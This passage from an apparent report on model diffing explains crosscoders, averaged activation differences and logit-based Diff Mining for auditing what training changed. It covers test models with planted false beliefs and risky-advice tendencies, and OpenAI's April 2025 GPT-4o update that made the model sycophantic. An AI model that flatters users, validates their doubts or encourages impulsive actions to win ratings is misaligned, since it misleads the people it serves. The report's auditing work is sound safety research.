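new activations ≈ a₁d₁(new) + a₂d₂(new) + …

An auditor then compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

share = length of d(new) / (length of d(old) + length of d(new)).

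A share near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature about equally. A share near 1 suggests that training introduced it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that comparing models with a crosscoder can produce false differences. The original training method penalises long directions. If a feature matters only slightly in the old model, shrinking its old direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the error, and the feature then looks new. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder represents the same concept in the old model with a different combination of features.

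Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version. The original crosscoder, trained with an L1 penalty, found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most of them also helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. A crosscoder that instead keeps a fixed number of the most active features largely avoided this problem. It found features for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences. The last of these activated much more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?"

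The researchers measured how much the crosscoder had captured by feeding the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers and correcting them with the crosscoder's features. This removed 78% of the difference from the chat model's normal output over the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. Correcting with the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more over whole replies. An auditor who reads only the features therefore misses much of the change.

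According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current methods cannot distinguish this from a new feature. Even a new feature may not affect what the model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes some apparent differences between models to how researchers trained the set of features.

### Small changes and different architectures

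Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow training, because capturing a few rare changes does little to improve how well they reconstruct activations. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve 80% of the features for differences between the two versions of a model and add a training loss for predicting how the versions' activations differ. They tested this on ten models with planted changes, such as false facts about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice.

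Their method found a relevant feature in all ten, compared with four to six for older crosscoders. The researchers also tested the features by intervening. When they added the baking feature to the original model's activations, the model began to agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had rejected before.

Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% across the ten models, but they count a method's failure to find a planted change as a false positive, when it is a false negative. Their comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence. Every reserved feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not detect a difference where none existed. This is an easy test, though, because a real update also brings many harmless changes that an auditor could mistake for the one she is looking for.

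Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extend the method to models with different designs by giving each model its own set of features in addition to a shared set. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found features for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and for American exceptionalism in Llama. In an artificial test where the true differences were known, their design found more of them but usually reported more false ones too. They consider this trade-off worthwhile because missing a fault is worse for a safety auditor than making an unnecessary check, though whether it suits a particular auditor depends on how many checks she can carry out.

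### Averaging the difference in activations

A simpler method subtracts one version's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues run both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and average the difference at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (new activations − old activations).

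They then translate δ into words, and add a multiple of it to the new model's activations to exaggerate what training changed. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice started to write about tripling the risk to make returns when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

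However, these test models were unusually easy to read because their training examples all concerned one subject, so the models learned to keep that subject slightly active all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. Broad training, like that used to turn a basic model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Since commercial updates usually combine many kinds of data, the 91% probably overstates what this method would find in one.

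Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get further with less access. They need only the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. For each position in a set of ordinary texts, they calculate

difference for a token = new score − old score,

list the tokens whose scores rose most, and count which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model trained on false baking facts might favour "cake" even in texts about something else, though the rise would usually be too small to change what it writes. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation differences at every mixture the researchers tried, including two parts of unrelated text to one part of special training. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them.

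### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal (a score that training is designed to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

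A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal prefers an honest reply to a flattering one by 0.2, and that user ratings prefer the flattering one by 0.3. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest reply wins by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. If they have a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.)

OpenAI's prepared tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the user trial in deciding to release the model, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday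 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be small.

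Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy before release. This is plausible, since a comparison does not require anyone to think of sycophancy first. But nobody has shown it for this update, which combined several changes and so may have left traces that are harder to interpret than those of a model trained on one subject. The sycophancy was also visible in ordinary replies, so a test that asked both versions to judge the same bad ideas might have caught it without access to activations, though someone would have had to think of writing that test.

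### What an outside auditor can use

For an open model, an outsider with enough computing power can use all these methods, as long as both versions remain available to download. For a closed commercial model, the usable methods depend on what the provider returns.

| Method | What it needs | Possible for an outsider with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers and comparisons of replies | Replies | Yes |
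| Diff Mining | Scores for every possible next token, from both versions | Only if the provider supplies them |
| Probes, including repaired and angle-based ones | Activations | Only with the developer's cooperation |
| Crosscoders and activation differences | Activations from both versions, and the ability to alter them for some tests | Only with the developer's cooperation |

Comparing replies to individual questions can reveal changes that an average score hides. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on individual test questions. Results changed reliably on 21% of the questions for one model and 28% for the other, but improvements and deteriorations partly cancelled out in the overall accuracy gain. Asking each question only once would have missed 42% of these changes, so the paper recommends asking at least three times. *Understanding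 AI from the Inside* describes a method in which a language model reads many pairs of replies from two versions and summarises how they differ. This method matched one based on SAE features on many measures and found more abstract differences in behaviour.

An outsider has to save the old version's replies before the provider retires it. A developer that wants to repair probes or compute average activation differences later can likewise save the old version's activations on a fixed set of texts. But Delta-Crosscoder needs the old version to process replies written by the new one, so the developer must keep the old model runnable after the update.
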